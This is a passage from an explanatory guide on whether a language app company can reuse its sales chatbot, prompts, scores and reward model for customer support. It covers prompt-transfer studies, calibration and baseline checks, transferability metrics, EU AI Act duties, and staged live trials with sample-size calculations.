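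Whether this helps in support depends on how engagement relates to solved problems. Suppose the company trains a new support scorer whose correlation with value to the customer is 0.4. Using it alone to choose among 16 replies raises value by 0.71 standard deviations. If the company averages it with an engagement score that is independent of it and has a correlation of −0.1 with value, the correlation of the average is (0.4 − 0.1)/√2, or 0.21, and the gain falls to 0.37. If engagement instead has a correlation of +0.2 with value, the gain rises slightly, to 0.75. The company can't tell which case applies from how well the old model predicts engagement, so staff would first have to judge some pairs of support replies.

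## Reusing a prompt

The sales prompt is plain text and quick to reuse, so the language app company may be tempted to skip the tests it would run on a fine-tuned chatbot.

### How people and programs optimise prompts

Let f(x; θ, p) be the answer that a model with weights θ gives to an input x under a prompt p. Optimising the prompt means looking for the wording p that minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x; θ, p), y)

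over a set of examples, where y is the desired result and ℓ measures how far the answer falls short of it. The weights stay fixed. The best wording depends on the examples, on the measure ℓ and on the particular model. A new task changes the examples and usually the measure, while a new model changes θ, so the two kinds of move can fail for different reasons.

When people optimise a prompt by hand, luck partly determines which wording wins. Suppose ten wordings are equally good, and each turns 10% of visitors into subscribers. If the company tries each on 200 visitors, the standard error of each result is 2.1 points, and the highest of the ten results will be 13.3% on average. The extra 3.3 points won't recur, even when the prompt is still used for sales. Automatic searches have the same problem. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the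 examples used for tuning but 5.2 on new ones.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, compared six programs that search for better prompts, testing them on eight models. Every search started from a one-line instruction to find the best move in a chess puzzle. The simplest programs leave the instruction alone and add examples that the model has already solved. Others have a second model write new instructions and keep the ones that score best. A program called GEPA also shows the second model the failed answers, with comments on what went wrong, so that it can revise the instruction to prevent those errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest average gain, from 26.3% of the test puzzles solved to 33.9%. Four of the eight models had no significant gain from any program.

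Besides stating a goal, a tuned prompt usually sets a format for the answers and priorities among instructions, such as whether "explain every charge" overrides "be brief". It may also contain workarounds for one model's errors. For example, if a company's old chatbot kept inventing student discounts, someone may have added "never mention students", and that line may remain after the company replaces the chatbot.

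Prompts can keep traces of the examples used to tune them. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) print several prompts that they evolved with versions of GEPA. A question-answering prompt includes a warning not to confuse different "Pools" in a tournament, and a fact-checking prompt mentions a royal wedding dress.

### Moving a prompt to another task

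Liu and colleagues also evolved prompts for four tasks on a small Qwen model, then tested each prompt on all four. The tasks were answering questions that need several facts, obeying constraints on how to write, checking a claim against evidence, and removing personal details from a text. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Prompt tuned for | Multi-step questions | Writing constraints | Fact verification | Redaction |
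|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 80.3 | 81.1 | 10.0 | 46.6 |
| Writing constraints | 6.4 | 86.7 | 12.0 | 52.5 |
| Fact verification | 4.4 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| Redaction | 3.4 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

On each task, the prompt tuned for it scored highest, and some prompts tuned for other tasks scored far lower. Scores on writing constraints dropped less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a lenient scoring program.

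Differences in output format probably explain part of the collapse. The researchers moved only the instruction text, and each prompt specifies its own format. The fact-checking prompt requires one of three verdicts, while the redaction prompt requires a rewritten text and a note on the changes. Random guessing among the three verdicts would score about 33%, so a score of 0.0 suggests that the model hardly ever gave a verdict the scoring program could count. Each test also had only 30 or 50 items. The table has no scores for an unoptimised prompt, so it can't establish negative transfer.

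A score of zero is easy to notice, but a sales prompt reused in customer support would probably produce fluent, correctly formatted replies. Staff would have to read them closely to see that they steer customers towards a purchase.

Prompts seem to transfer better when the old task contains the new one. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for five tasks in a simple grid game. The hardest was to put one object next to another, which requires finding an object, picking it up and carrying it. A prompt tuned for this task succeeded in 65.0% of attempts at opening doors, compared with 54% for the unoptimised prompt. It succeeded in 90.8% of attempts at picking things up, about 5 points below the unoptimised prompt's 96%.

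Prompts tuned for opening doors did poorly on other tasks. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the rules about keys and locks are too specific to help there. No prompt tuned on a simpler task raised success on the hardest task above 15%. These results come from one model and one game, and with 120 attempts per result, the 11-point gain on doors could be luck. If the pattern holds more widely, a support prompt tuned on disputed charges might also work for password resets, but one tuned on password resets would be little help with disputed charges.

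Sales and support overlap, but neither contains the other, and the chess study has a comparable case. Lesort and colleagues took prompts tuned on puzzles, which test tactics, and used them in the opening moves of real games, which also require judgement in balanced positions. Flash Lite's moves went from being an average of 56.0 hundredths of a pawn worse than the best available move to 52.7, and none of the three models improved significantly. The other two models were checkmated less often, and with 30 games per prompt the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

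Older research transferred soft prompts between tasks. A soft prompt is a list of numbers, learned by training, that developers feed to a model ahead of the text. In 2021, researchers at Google introduced SPoT, which uses a soft prompt learned on one task as the starting point for learning another. Training then adapts the prompt to the new task, a step that is missing when someone pastes a sales prompt into a support channel.

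### Moving a prompt to another model

The company might also run support on a cheaper model than the one it uses for sales. If it changes the task and the model together and the results are bad, it won't know which change caused them.

Lesort and colleagues kept the puzzles the same and gave prompts tuned for one model to others. Of 49 such transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Jev raised accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6%, above the 16.3% average for the best program tuned on DeepSeek. The Flash Lite prompt, which produced the largest gain on the model it was tuned for, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others.

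Jev can only choose from a list of legal moves, so a search can't raise Jev's score by correcting the format of its answers. The search has to find better chess advice, which may be why the prompt helped other models. Lesort and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Other results are less favourable. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tuned a prompt for each of 11 models on a task that asks whether one text follows from another, then gave each prompt to the other ten. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with each model's starting prompt. They argue that this happened because a tuned prompt adapts to one model's pattern of failures, and other models fail in different ways.

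Reusing a prompt can sometimes lower a model's score sharply, even when the average loss is small. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, tuning a prompt for a small Qwen model raised its score from 50.7 to 52.3. With a prompt tuned for Gemini, the same model scored 23.6 because it missed most of the errors. Some of this loss may be due to batch size, since Qwen seems to have corrected 15 sentences at a time with the Gemini prompt and five with its own. In *APO-DD* (2026), a study of separating tangled conversations, some prompts tuned for a Qwen model did worse on a Gemma model than the prompt that tuning started from.

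Whether a moved prompt counts as a success also depends on what it is compared with. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) moved three prompts for questions about images, each from a different model, to a new model. It reports that all three scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt tuned on the new model with a rival method, but lower than a prompt tuned there with the same method as the moved prompts. When *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) moved prompts for creative writing to larger models, the answers became more varied and original but lost some quality.

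In 7 of Liu and colleagues' 12 comparisons, a prompt moved from another model did worse than one tuned for the new model. They call their prompts portable between models, and one moved prompt did beat the tuned one by 25 points. It is reasonable to start a new search from a moved prompt, but risky to deploy it unchanged.

### Reusing an agent's notes

Some chatbots are agents, meaning they can also take actions such as running code or issuing a refund. An agent may store notes on past jobs, and its software then adds to the next job's prompt whichever notes look most relevant. The prompt therefore varies between customers, and nobody reads every version.

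*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) tested whether notes from some coding tasks help with others. For each of six sets of tasks, an agent received three notes at a time, all from the other five sets. Within three attempts, it solved an average of 52.3% of tasks without notes, 53.4% when the notes were raw records of earlier commands and their output, and 56.0% when they were general lessons that left out file names and other details. The raw records lowered the score on two of the six sets.

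Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the required output format and testing a change before submitting it. Reused algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. Kim and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent solved without notes but failed with them, and identified three ways notes mislead. They don't report how common each one is. The support examples below are invented.

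- **A note looks relevant but isn't.** A sales note that says "when price comes up, suggest the annual plan" could surface when a subscriber disputes the price on her bill.
- **A note about checking creates false confidence.** The agent relies on a superficial check of its own instead of the real requirement. It might treat "the customer said thanks" as proof that the refund went through.
- **A good practice is applied where it doesn't belong.** An agent that always compares three plans before answering would waste the time of someone who has lost her password.

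Selecting better notes might help, but it is hard to do. Kim and colleagues had a model pick the three most helpful notes from 20 candidates, and separately had one rewrite the notes to suit the new task. On three sets of tasks, picking solved 59.8% and rewriting solved 60.8%, while choosing the notes with the most similar text solved 63.0%. For the language app, it may be easier to clean the notes beforehand, keeping lessons such as "look up the customer's plan before quoting a price" and deleting those meant to close a sale.

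### A sales prompt, line by line

Here is a short sales prompt of the kind the company might have, with a verdict on each line for use in support.

| Line in the sales prompt | In support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You are Lia, the app's cheerful guide. | Mostly harmless | The name does no damage, but an instruction to be warm can make a model less accurate. |
| State only prices and features that are in the catalogue. | Still serves | It should also cover refund terms and deadlines, where a wrong answer costs more. |
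| Find out what the customer needs before you recommend anything. | Still serves | The chatbot has to know what went wrong before it can suggest a fix. |
| Tell new visitors about the free month. | Harmless | Subscribers aren't new visitors, so the line should rarely apply. |
| Answer every objection with a benefit of the app. | Conflicts | "You charged me twice" calls for a look at the payment records. |
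| If the customer wants to leave, offer 20% off. | Conflicts | It delays someone who has already decided to cancel. |
| End every reply with a step towards subscribing. | Conflicts | She already subscribes, so the chatbot may push a dearer plan. |
| Hand over to a colleague only if the customer asks twice. | Conflicts | It suits questions where a mistake loses £5, but a wrong refund answer loses £60. |
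| Keep replies under 50 words. | Conflicts at times | A refund procedure may not fit, and the chatbot could drop the deadline. |

The 20% discount is the least clear case. A subscriber who is leaving because of the price may be glad of it, so the offer can stay as long as it doesn't stand between her and the cancellation link. A support version could read:

- You are Lia, the app's support assistant. Be polite, and correct the customer if the records show that she is mistaken.
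- State only prices, features, refund terms and deadlines that are in the catalogue or the refund policy.
- Find out what went wrong before you suggest a fix.
- If the customer questions a charge, check the payment records before you answer.
- If she asks to cancel, give her the cancellation link first. You may then mention one current offer, once.
- End with the next step towards solving her problem. If it is solved, add nothing.
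- Hand over to a colleague if she asks, or if the policy doesn't clearly settle a question about a refund.
- Keep replies short, but never leave out a step or a deadline.
- If these rules conflict, correct information about her money comes first.

The lines about payment records and conflicting rules have no counterpart in the sales prompt. Whoever rewrites an old prompt can find instructions that no longer fit by going through it line by line, but should also read a few dozen real complaints to find out which instructions are missing.

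The new prompt doesn't change any weights either. If the company gives it to the fine-tuned sales chatbot, the chatbot may still push the annual plan because it was trained to, and the same prompt might work better on the parent model.

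## Checks on stored data and test conversations

The language app company can find many of the problems its sales tools would have in a new job before any customer encounters them. The six checks below need only past records, test conversations and staff time, and the cheapest come first. Every tool needs the written record in step 1. The sign-up score then needs steps 2 and 3, the chatbot and its prompt need steps 4 and 5, and the reward model needs step 6.

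### 1. Write down the old job and the new one

The input is whatever documents exist about the tool, such as training notes, the vendor's contract and the model card, a short document many developers publish to describe a model's training, test results and intended uses. For the sales chatbot, the record might look like this.

| | Sales | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The customer moves towards a purchase | The problem is solved and stays solved for a week |
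| Time to observe it | Minutes to days | One contact plus a week |
| Cost of a wrong answer | About £5 | Up to £60 for a missed refund |
| Who mostly bears it | The company | The customer |
| Who writes in | Visitors who are curious | Subscribers, many of them upset |
| Developer's stated use | Product questions | Not mentioned |

The only calculation is a rough estimate of what each kind of error would cost. The company should stop if nobody knows what the tool was tuned for, if nobody can define the new outcome in a way that staff could record, or if the developer's documents rule out the new use. If the model card doesn't mention support, the developer probably never tested the tool for it, but that is no reason to stop. The record can't show whether the tool works.

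In the European Union, a new use can also bring new legal duties. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under *Article 25* of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider of high-risk AI. The original provider must then cooperate, which includes telling the company about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider doesn't have this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the company should read the provider's terms first.

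*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU product law covers.

Moving a chatbot from sales to support probably wouldn't make it high-risk. The Act's credit category, for example, excludes systems used only for marketing or customer service, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. But if the company let people pay for a year in instalments and used its sign-up score to decide who qualified, the company might be assessing creditworthiness.

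A disclaimer may not protect a vendor either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote them. These guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was preparing separate ones on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, notes that the purpose of a general-purpose system can also be hard to define. A company that builds on such a system should therefore write down the purpose it intends.

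### 2. Compare the old score with the new outcome

The check on the sign-up score uses past subscribers for whom the company knows both the original score and whether they were still paying after six months. The score has to be the one saved at the time, because a score recalculated today could use information that arrived later.

Suppose the company has 400 such subscribers, 300 who came from the free-month advertisement and 100 who came because a teacher recommended the app. Every score in the first group is higher than every score in the second. Staff split each group into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half and count how many subscribers in each half stayed.

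| Group | Stayed, higher-scoring half | Stayed, lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Free-month advertisement | 36 of 150 (24%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |
| Teacher's recommendation | 37 of 50 (74%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Across all 400 people, the AUC is about 0.31, well below the 0.5 that guessing would give. Within each group, people with higher scores stayed more often by 8 points, but the standard errors are about 5 and 9 points, so both differences could be chance. The company shouldn't use this score to rank its subscribers, and recording who came through a teacher would work far better.

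The company should not reuse the model if its AUC is near or below 0.5, or if its score ranks cases in the wrong order within any group the company plans to use it on. A good overall figure isn't enough, because it can hide differences between groups, as it did with the health-cost algorithm.

Past records also reflect what the company did at the time. If staff phoned everyone with a score above 0.3 and helped them get started, some of those people may have stayed because of the call. This step tests only prediction, so a score that passes may still be a poor guide to whom a call would help.

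### 3. Check the probabilities on target cases

A company that will act on a fixed threshold should check the model's calibration near that threshold. Staff take a set of target cases with known outcomes and group them into bands by the model's predicted probability. They then compare the average prediction in each band with the share of cases in which the outcome occurred.

In the earlier example of upgrade offers in support chats, the threshold was 0.6. Suppose 100 past chats have predictions between 0.6 and 0.7, with an average of 0.65, but only 42 of those customers wanted the upgrade, according to the records. The standard error is about 5 points, so the 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Each offer to this group would lose £9 on average (0.42 × £20 − 0.58 × £30).

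Given this result, the company should not use the raw scores. It could recalibrate them on half of the chats and check them on the other half. With only 20 chats in the band, the standard error would be 11 points and the check would be much less conclusive. Even good calibration doesn't show that the model can distinguish between customers, or how an upset customer would react to an offer.

### 4. Compare the fine-tune with its parent and a simple baseline

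This step uses recent complaints that were not in the training data of either the sales chatbot or its parent, with correct answers that staff have worked out from the records. Both models answer every complaint with the same support prompt and the same access to customer records. Staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The test also includes a simple baseline, such as the search box on the app's help pages.

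Suppose both chatbots are right on 160 of 200 complaints, both are wrong on 8, only the sales chatbot is right on 12, and only the parent is right on 20. The parent is then right 90% of the time and the sales chatbot 86%. Two equally good chatbots would split the 32 complaints that only one got right at least this unevenly about one time in five, so the parent may not really be better. But because the sales chatbot might bring sales habits with it, the company needs a reason to prefer it, and these results don't provide one.

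Staff should also add up what the errors cost. If each of the sales chatbot's 28 errors cost £5, the total would be £140. If 5 of the parent's 20 errors were about refund deadlines and cost £60 each, and the other 15 cost £5 each, its total would be £375. The company would then have a reason to prefer the sales chatbot, even though it made more errors. But five refund errors are too few to decide on, so the company should collect more refund questions first.

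The company should stop reusing the fine-tune if it is neither more accurate nor cheaper than its parent, or if it can't beat the help-page search. If the company plans to train the chatbot further, it should repeat the comparison after a short training trial, because the better starting point may not produce the better final model. These checks can't reveal errors that appear only in kinds of conversation missing from the test set.

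### An example of a careful transfer table

A company with several possible sources and several new jobs can put its results in a table, with a row for each source and a column for each job. A good example is *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026), which tested whether a classifier trained on one public collection of recordings could recognise infants' cries of pain in another.

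Wu used three collections of recordings and five sets of audio features: four from pretrained audio models and one of handcrafted measurements. For each feature set, Wu trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out recordings from all three. Six of the nine training and test combinations involve two different collections, so the five feature sets give 30 source-target results. The scores below, for two of the collections with the audio model CLAP, are macro-F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and give rare classes the same weight as common ones.

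| Trained on | Tested on donateacry | Tested on CryClass |
|---|---|---|
| donateacry | 0.508 | 0.597 |
| CryClass | 0.749 | 0.829 |

Comparing scores within each column of the table shows the effect of the training data. On donateacry, a noisy collection, training on CryClass gave a score 24 points higher than training on donateacry itself. On CryClass, training on donateacry gave a score 23 points lower than training on CryClass. Averaging over the table would hide these differences, because the two results with transfer and the two without it both average 0.67.

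In 18 of the 30 results, the classifier did significantly worse than one trained on the target collection (the abstract gives 17). With 30 tests, one or two would look significant by chance, so Wu applied a correction for multiple testing. Training on CryClass and testing on donateacry raised the score with all five kinds of features, but none of those gains was significant by itself.

The 18 results Wu calls negative transfer don't meet the formal definition given earlier, because Wu trained these classifiers on the source alone, not on the source and target together. When Wu combined donateacry and CryClass under a common set of labels, the classifier beat one trained on the target alone in all four cases tested. A sales chatbot could likewise be worse than a support-trained one at first but still be a good starting point for further training.

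Translating the recordings' labels into a common set made a large difference. In one case, pooling scored 0.435 with the original labels and 0.806 with the common ones. Sales and support records could cause the same problem if "closed" means a completed sale in one system and a finished complaint in the other. Wu reports that pooling with common labels was the best method in all four cases, but the paper's figures include an exception, where training on CryClass alone scored 0.786 and pooling scored 0.706.

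Much of the work went into keeping test recordings out of the training data. Wu removed 1,247 duplicates before splitting the collections, then found re-encoded copies that exact matching had missed. Removing 65 suspicious test recordings changed the scores without transfer by at most 7 points, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A code audit found that the program had been ignoring a setting it was supposed to tune, so Wu reran the affected results. The language app company has similar risks because one complaint may be stored in both the chat logs and the billing system, and one customer may have written several times. It should remove copies and keep all of a customer's messages in either the training data or the test data.

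The audit also shows why a simple baseline is worth including. On donateacry's full set of labels, a standard classifier using handcrafted measurements scored 0.271, higher than two of the four pretrained models (0.205 and 0.219).

### Can a quick score replace these comparisons?

A company with dozens of candidate models can't afford to fine-tune them all. Transferability scores try to predict which would do best, using the target data but no fine-tuning. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed a score with three steps:

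1. Run the source model on each target example xᵢ and record q(z | xᵢ), the probability it gives to each of its old labels z.
2. Use the target examples to estimate P(y | z), the chance of each new label y given an old label z.
3. Predict each new label from the old ones and average the log of the probability given to the correct label yᵢ.

The result is

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log [Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) × q(z | xᵢ)].

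Suppose an old classifier sorts messages into "about to buy" and "about to leave", and the company wants one that recognises refund requests. In a sample of 100 support messages, the old model confidently labels 50 as "about to leave", and 40 of those are refund requests. It confidently labels the other 50 as "about to buy", and 5 of those are refund requests. LEEP scores are better the closer they are to zero. The score here is −0.41, compared with −0.69 if the old labels carried no information about refunds.

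LogME, which You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, introduced, uses the model's internal features instead of its old labels. It measures how well a linear formula with weights w could predict the target labels y from the features F. Choosing the best w would reward overfitting, so LogME averages over all possible weights:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(w) p(y | F, w) dw.

It then chooses the settings for the spread of the weights and the noise that make this value largest, takes the logarithm, and divides by the number of examples. A model scores well if many different weightings of its features would predict the labels, not just one finely adjusted weighting.

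LogME was originally tested on ten image models and nine datasets. Its rank correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning was at least about 0.5 and usually 0.7 or 0.8, which the paper translates into a 75% to 90% chance that the higher-scoring of two models is the better one. LEEP's correlation was negative on one dataset of textures. Computing LogME for one image model took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning the model with a proper search for settings took almost two days.

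Later tests have been much less favourable. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, point out that the usual benchmark includes several sizes of the same models, and the largest nearly always win. A fixed ranking that ignored the target data had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.57 for LogME. The gap between two scores was also a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On one dataset, the same LogME gap could correspond to a difference of 0.5 or 2.5 points.

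Small samples make the scores unstable. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven scores on eight medical datasets. LogME ranked the same source model best on one random sample of about 27 breast scans and worst on another. Even with all the data, the scores agreed poorly with the actual results, partly because the candidates performed so similarly. On blood cell images, every source model had an AUC above 0.99, so their order hardly mattered. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, also found that the scores' performance varied between settings.

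*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes a newer score for language models that correlated above 0.7 with how fine-tuning changed performance in different subject areas. The score could help a company plan a training run, but it doesn't test how a finished sales chatbot handles a complaint.

None of these formulas includes the cost of an error. If a missed refund request cost £600 instead of £60, LEEP and LogME would stay the same. When Claßen and colleagues judged models by AUC instead of accuracy, two measures that both ignore money, one source's rank on the breast scans changed by nine places. They also note that the scores don't show when using no source model would be better. The scores may help cut fifty candidates to five, but a company choosing between a sales chatbot and its parent would do better to go straight to step 4.

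### 5. Test replies to upset and mistaken customers

This step uses a set of conversations based on real complaints, with the correct answer and which errors would count as serious written down in advance. Complaints written as tidy questions are too easy a test. As described earlier, warmth-trained models made more errors when users were sad or held false beliefs, and a chatbot tuned for sales may have habits that appear only when a customer wants to leave.

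| Situation | Example message | Serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Upset | "This is the third time I've asked. Where is my money?" | Promising a refund that the records don't support |
| False belief | "I deleted the app in March, so you owe me three months." | Agreeing that deleting the app cancelled the plan |
| Cancellation | "Please cancel my plan today." | Making an offer without giving the cancellation link |
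| Refund | "I bought the annual plan 20 days ago. Can I still get a refund?" | Giving the wrong deadline |

Staff should write each problem in four versions: a plain question, one from an upset customer, one that includes a false belief, and one with both. They should then compare error rates across versions and count serious errors separately. If the chatbot gives the right refund deadline to a calm customer and the wrong one to an angry customer, it has the correct policy information but responds badly to pressure. In some conversations, the customer should keep disputing a correct answer for several turns.

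In tests, the chatbot should run as it would in support, with the real prompt, customer file and tools, since earlier sections showed that a user profile can make a model more agreeable. It's also worth running some tests in the format of the old sales chats, where bad habits may be more likely to appear.

Reuse should stop if serious errors are too common given the harm they cause, or if the chatbot becomes clearly less accurate when customers are upset. The test can't cover complaints that nobody thought to include, and it doesn't show what real customers would do after reading the replies.

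### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the chatbot makes no serious errors in 300 test conversations. Its true error rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

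| Tests without a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 10,000 complaints a year, a 1% rate of serious errors would mean 100 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each error costs. In the earlier refund example, the chatbot needed to be right about 98.4% of the time, or wrong at most once in 62 answers, to be worth using instead of a person. About 186 refund questions answered without a mistake would be enough to support that. If a wrong answer cost £600 instead of £60, the limit would be one error in 602 answers, and the company would need about 1,800 test questions answered without a mistake.

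The tests have to be independent. Running 30 conversations ten times each gives less evidence than running 300 different conversations, because a chatbot that handles a message well once will probably do so again. In the infant-cry audit, one classifier got all 30 test recordings right, and Wu calculates that its true accuracy could still be as low as 88.4%. (This is lower than the table implies because Wu used a two-sided interval, which is more cautious.) Pooling three runs raises Wu's lower limit to 96.0%, but those runs used the same 30 recordings and hardly differed, so 88.4% is the safer figure.

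A clean result also applies only to the mix of conversations in the test. If 280 of the 300 were about passwords, the result would be weak evidence about how the model handles refunds. If staff find an error, rewrite the prompt and get a clean result on the same 300 conversations, they have shown only that they fixed that error. They need new conversations to estimate the error rate again.

### 6. Test a reward model by what it selects

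To test the engagement reward model, the company has it score pairs of support replies to the same complaint. Experienced support staff, who don't see the scores, choose the reply in each pair that would better solve the problem, and the company calculates how often the model scores the same reply higher. Two people should judge some of the pairs independently. If they agree only 75% of the time, 70% agreement between the model and staff is a good result.

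With 400 pairs, agreement near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. A result of 52% therefore gives no evidence that the model is useful for support, and the company should stop there. If agreement is clearly above 50%, the company still has to check for over-optimisation when the model chooses among many replies.

The chatbot writes 64 replies to each of 200 new complaints. The reward model picks the best of the first 1, 4, 16 and 64, and staff judge the selected replies without knowing how many replies the model chose from. This takes at most 800 judgments. The company plots the share of good replies against n, the number of replies the model chose from. The results might look like this.

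| Replies to choose from | Average reward score | Replies that staff judge would solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 16 | 0.69 | 60% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 51% |

The reward score keeps rising, but the share of good replies goes from 61% to 64% and then falls to 51%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the rise could easily be chance, while the fall probably isn't. The company shouldn't use this reward model for support, even with n = 4, because it would pay for extra replies with no clear benefit. If quality had risen clearly up to n = 16 and then fallen, the company could have used the model with n = 16 after confirming the gain on new complaints.

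Staff should record serious errors separately here too, because invented refund promises could increase even as the share of good replies rises. The test also doesn't show what would happen if the company trained a chatbot against the reward model. To find out, staff would have to repeat the judgments on the trained chatbot's replies.

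## Live trials before full reuse

Stored data can show that a tool is unfit for a new job, but not what would happen if the company used it. The app's support records contain only customers' reactions to the current chatbot, so they can't show how those customers would have reacted to another one. Comparing customers who happened to get different treatment doesn't solve this, for the same reason that ordinary records couldn't show whether retention calls work.

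*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising for 21 months. More ads led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. But when the researchers applied standard statistical methods to non-random variation in advertising, the results suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions.

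### Learning from logged decisions

Past records can show the effect of a decision if the old system made it partly at random and recorded the probabilities. Suppose the app's old system offered a free week to some subscribers who complained, and light users had a higher chance of getting the offer than heavy users. The company wants to know how many would stay if everyone got it.

| Subscribers who complained | Chance of an offer | Got the offer | Stayed after the offer |
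|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 light users | 80% | 800 | 400 |
| 1,000 heavy users | 20% | 200 | 180 |

Of the 1,000 people who got the offer, 58% stayed, but this group has too many light users. Inverse propensity scoring, which the Amazon researchers used to compare targeting rules, corrects for that by dividing the number who stayed in each user group by that group's chance of getting the offer. The estimate is 400/0.8 + 180/0.2 = 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70%.

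In general, if π₀(a | x) is the old system's probability of taking action a for a customer with characteristics x, and π(a | x) is the new rule's probability, the estimated average outcome under the new rule is

(1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ.

The method fails if the old system never took an action that the new rule would take. If it always handed refund questions to a person, its logs contain nothing about what happens when a chatbot answers them. Very small probabilities are almost as bad. If heavy users had a 1% chance of the offer, only about ten of them would have got it, each would count as 100 people, and one more departure would lower the estimate by 5 points. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, also point out that the method doesn't use cases where a fixed new rule and the old system chose different actions, which leaves little data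 if their choices often differ.

The method therefore suits choices among a few actions, such as whether to make an offer. It is of little use for comparing two chatbots' wording, because the old chatbot would almost never have written the new one's exact replies. The company needs a live trial to make that comparison.

### Silent running, staged release and a holdout group

A live trial can start without risk to customers. In silent running, the new chatbot receives real messages and writes replies, but customers see only the current system's replies. The company has to disable the new chatbot's ability to take actions such as issuing refunds. Staff can then find out whether the chatbot gets the records it needs, how long it takes and how often it would hand over. They can't see how customers would respond to it, because after the first reply customers are responding to what the current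 system wrote.

Next, the company releases the chatbot to a small random group of customers, then to a larger one, and finally to most customers. It keeps a random set of customers, called a holdout group, on the old system so that it can still compare the two.

| Stage | Who gets the new chatbot | Continue if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody | Staff judge its replies at least as accurate as the present ones | Its replies are clearly less accurate |
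| First release | 200 customers | Staff read every conversation and find no serious error | It promises a refund that the records don't support |
| Trial | Half of the customers who contact support | Churn falls and repeat contacts don't rise | Complaints or wrong refund answers pass a set limit |
| Expansion | 90% of customers | The holdout group does no better over the next year | Customers in the holdout group are clearly more likely to stay |

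The company should write down these rules before it sees any results. With 20 measures to choose from, someone who wants the chatbot to succeed can probably find one that improved by chance. Repeated checking also makes chance findings more likely. If staff test for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. They can still stop the trial at once for a serious error, which doesn't need a significance test.

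The company should randomly assign customers, rather than individual conversations, to a chatbot so that nobody switches chatbots halfway through a complaint. It should also avoid retraining either chatbot on conversations from the trial, because that would change the chatbots the trial is meant to compare.

### How many customers a trial needs

Suppose 10% of customers who contact support leave within six months, and the company hopes the new chatbot will reduce this to 8%. With two equal groups, the number of customers needed in each is about

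n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two churn rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that a chatbot with no effect would produce a significant difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real fall to 8% four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 customers in each group.

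Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of customers needed. To detect a fall from 10% to 9%, the company would need about 13,500 in each group. It should also count only customers who contact support. If it included all subscribers and only one in ten wrote in, a 2-point fall among those who did would be a 0.2-point fall overall, and each group would need about 350,000 people.

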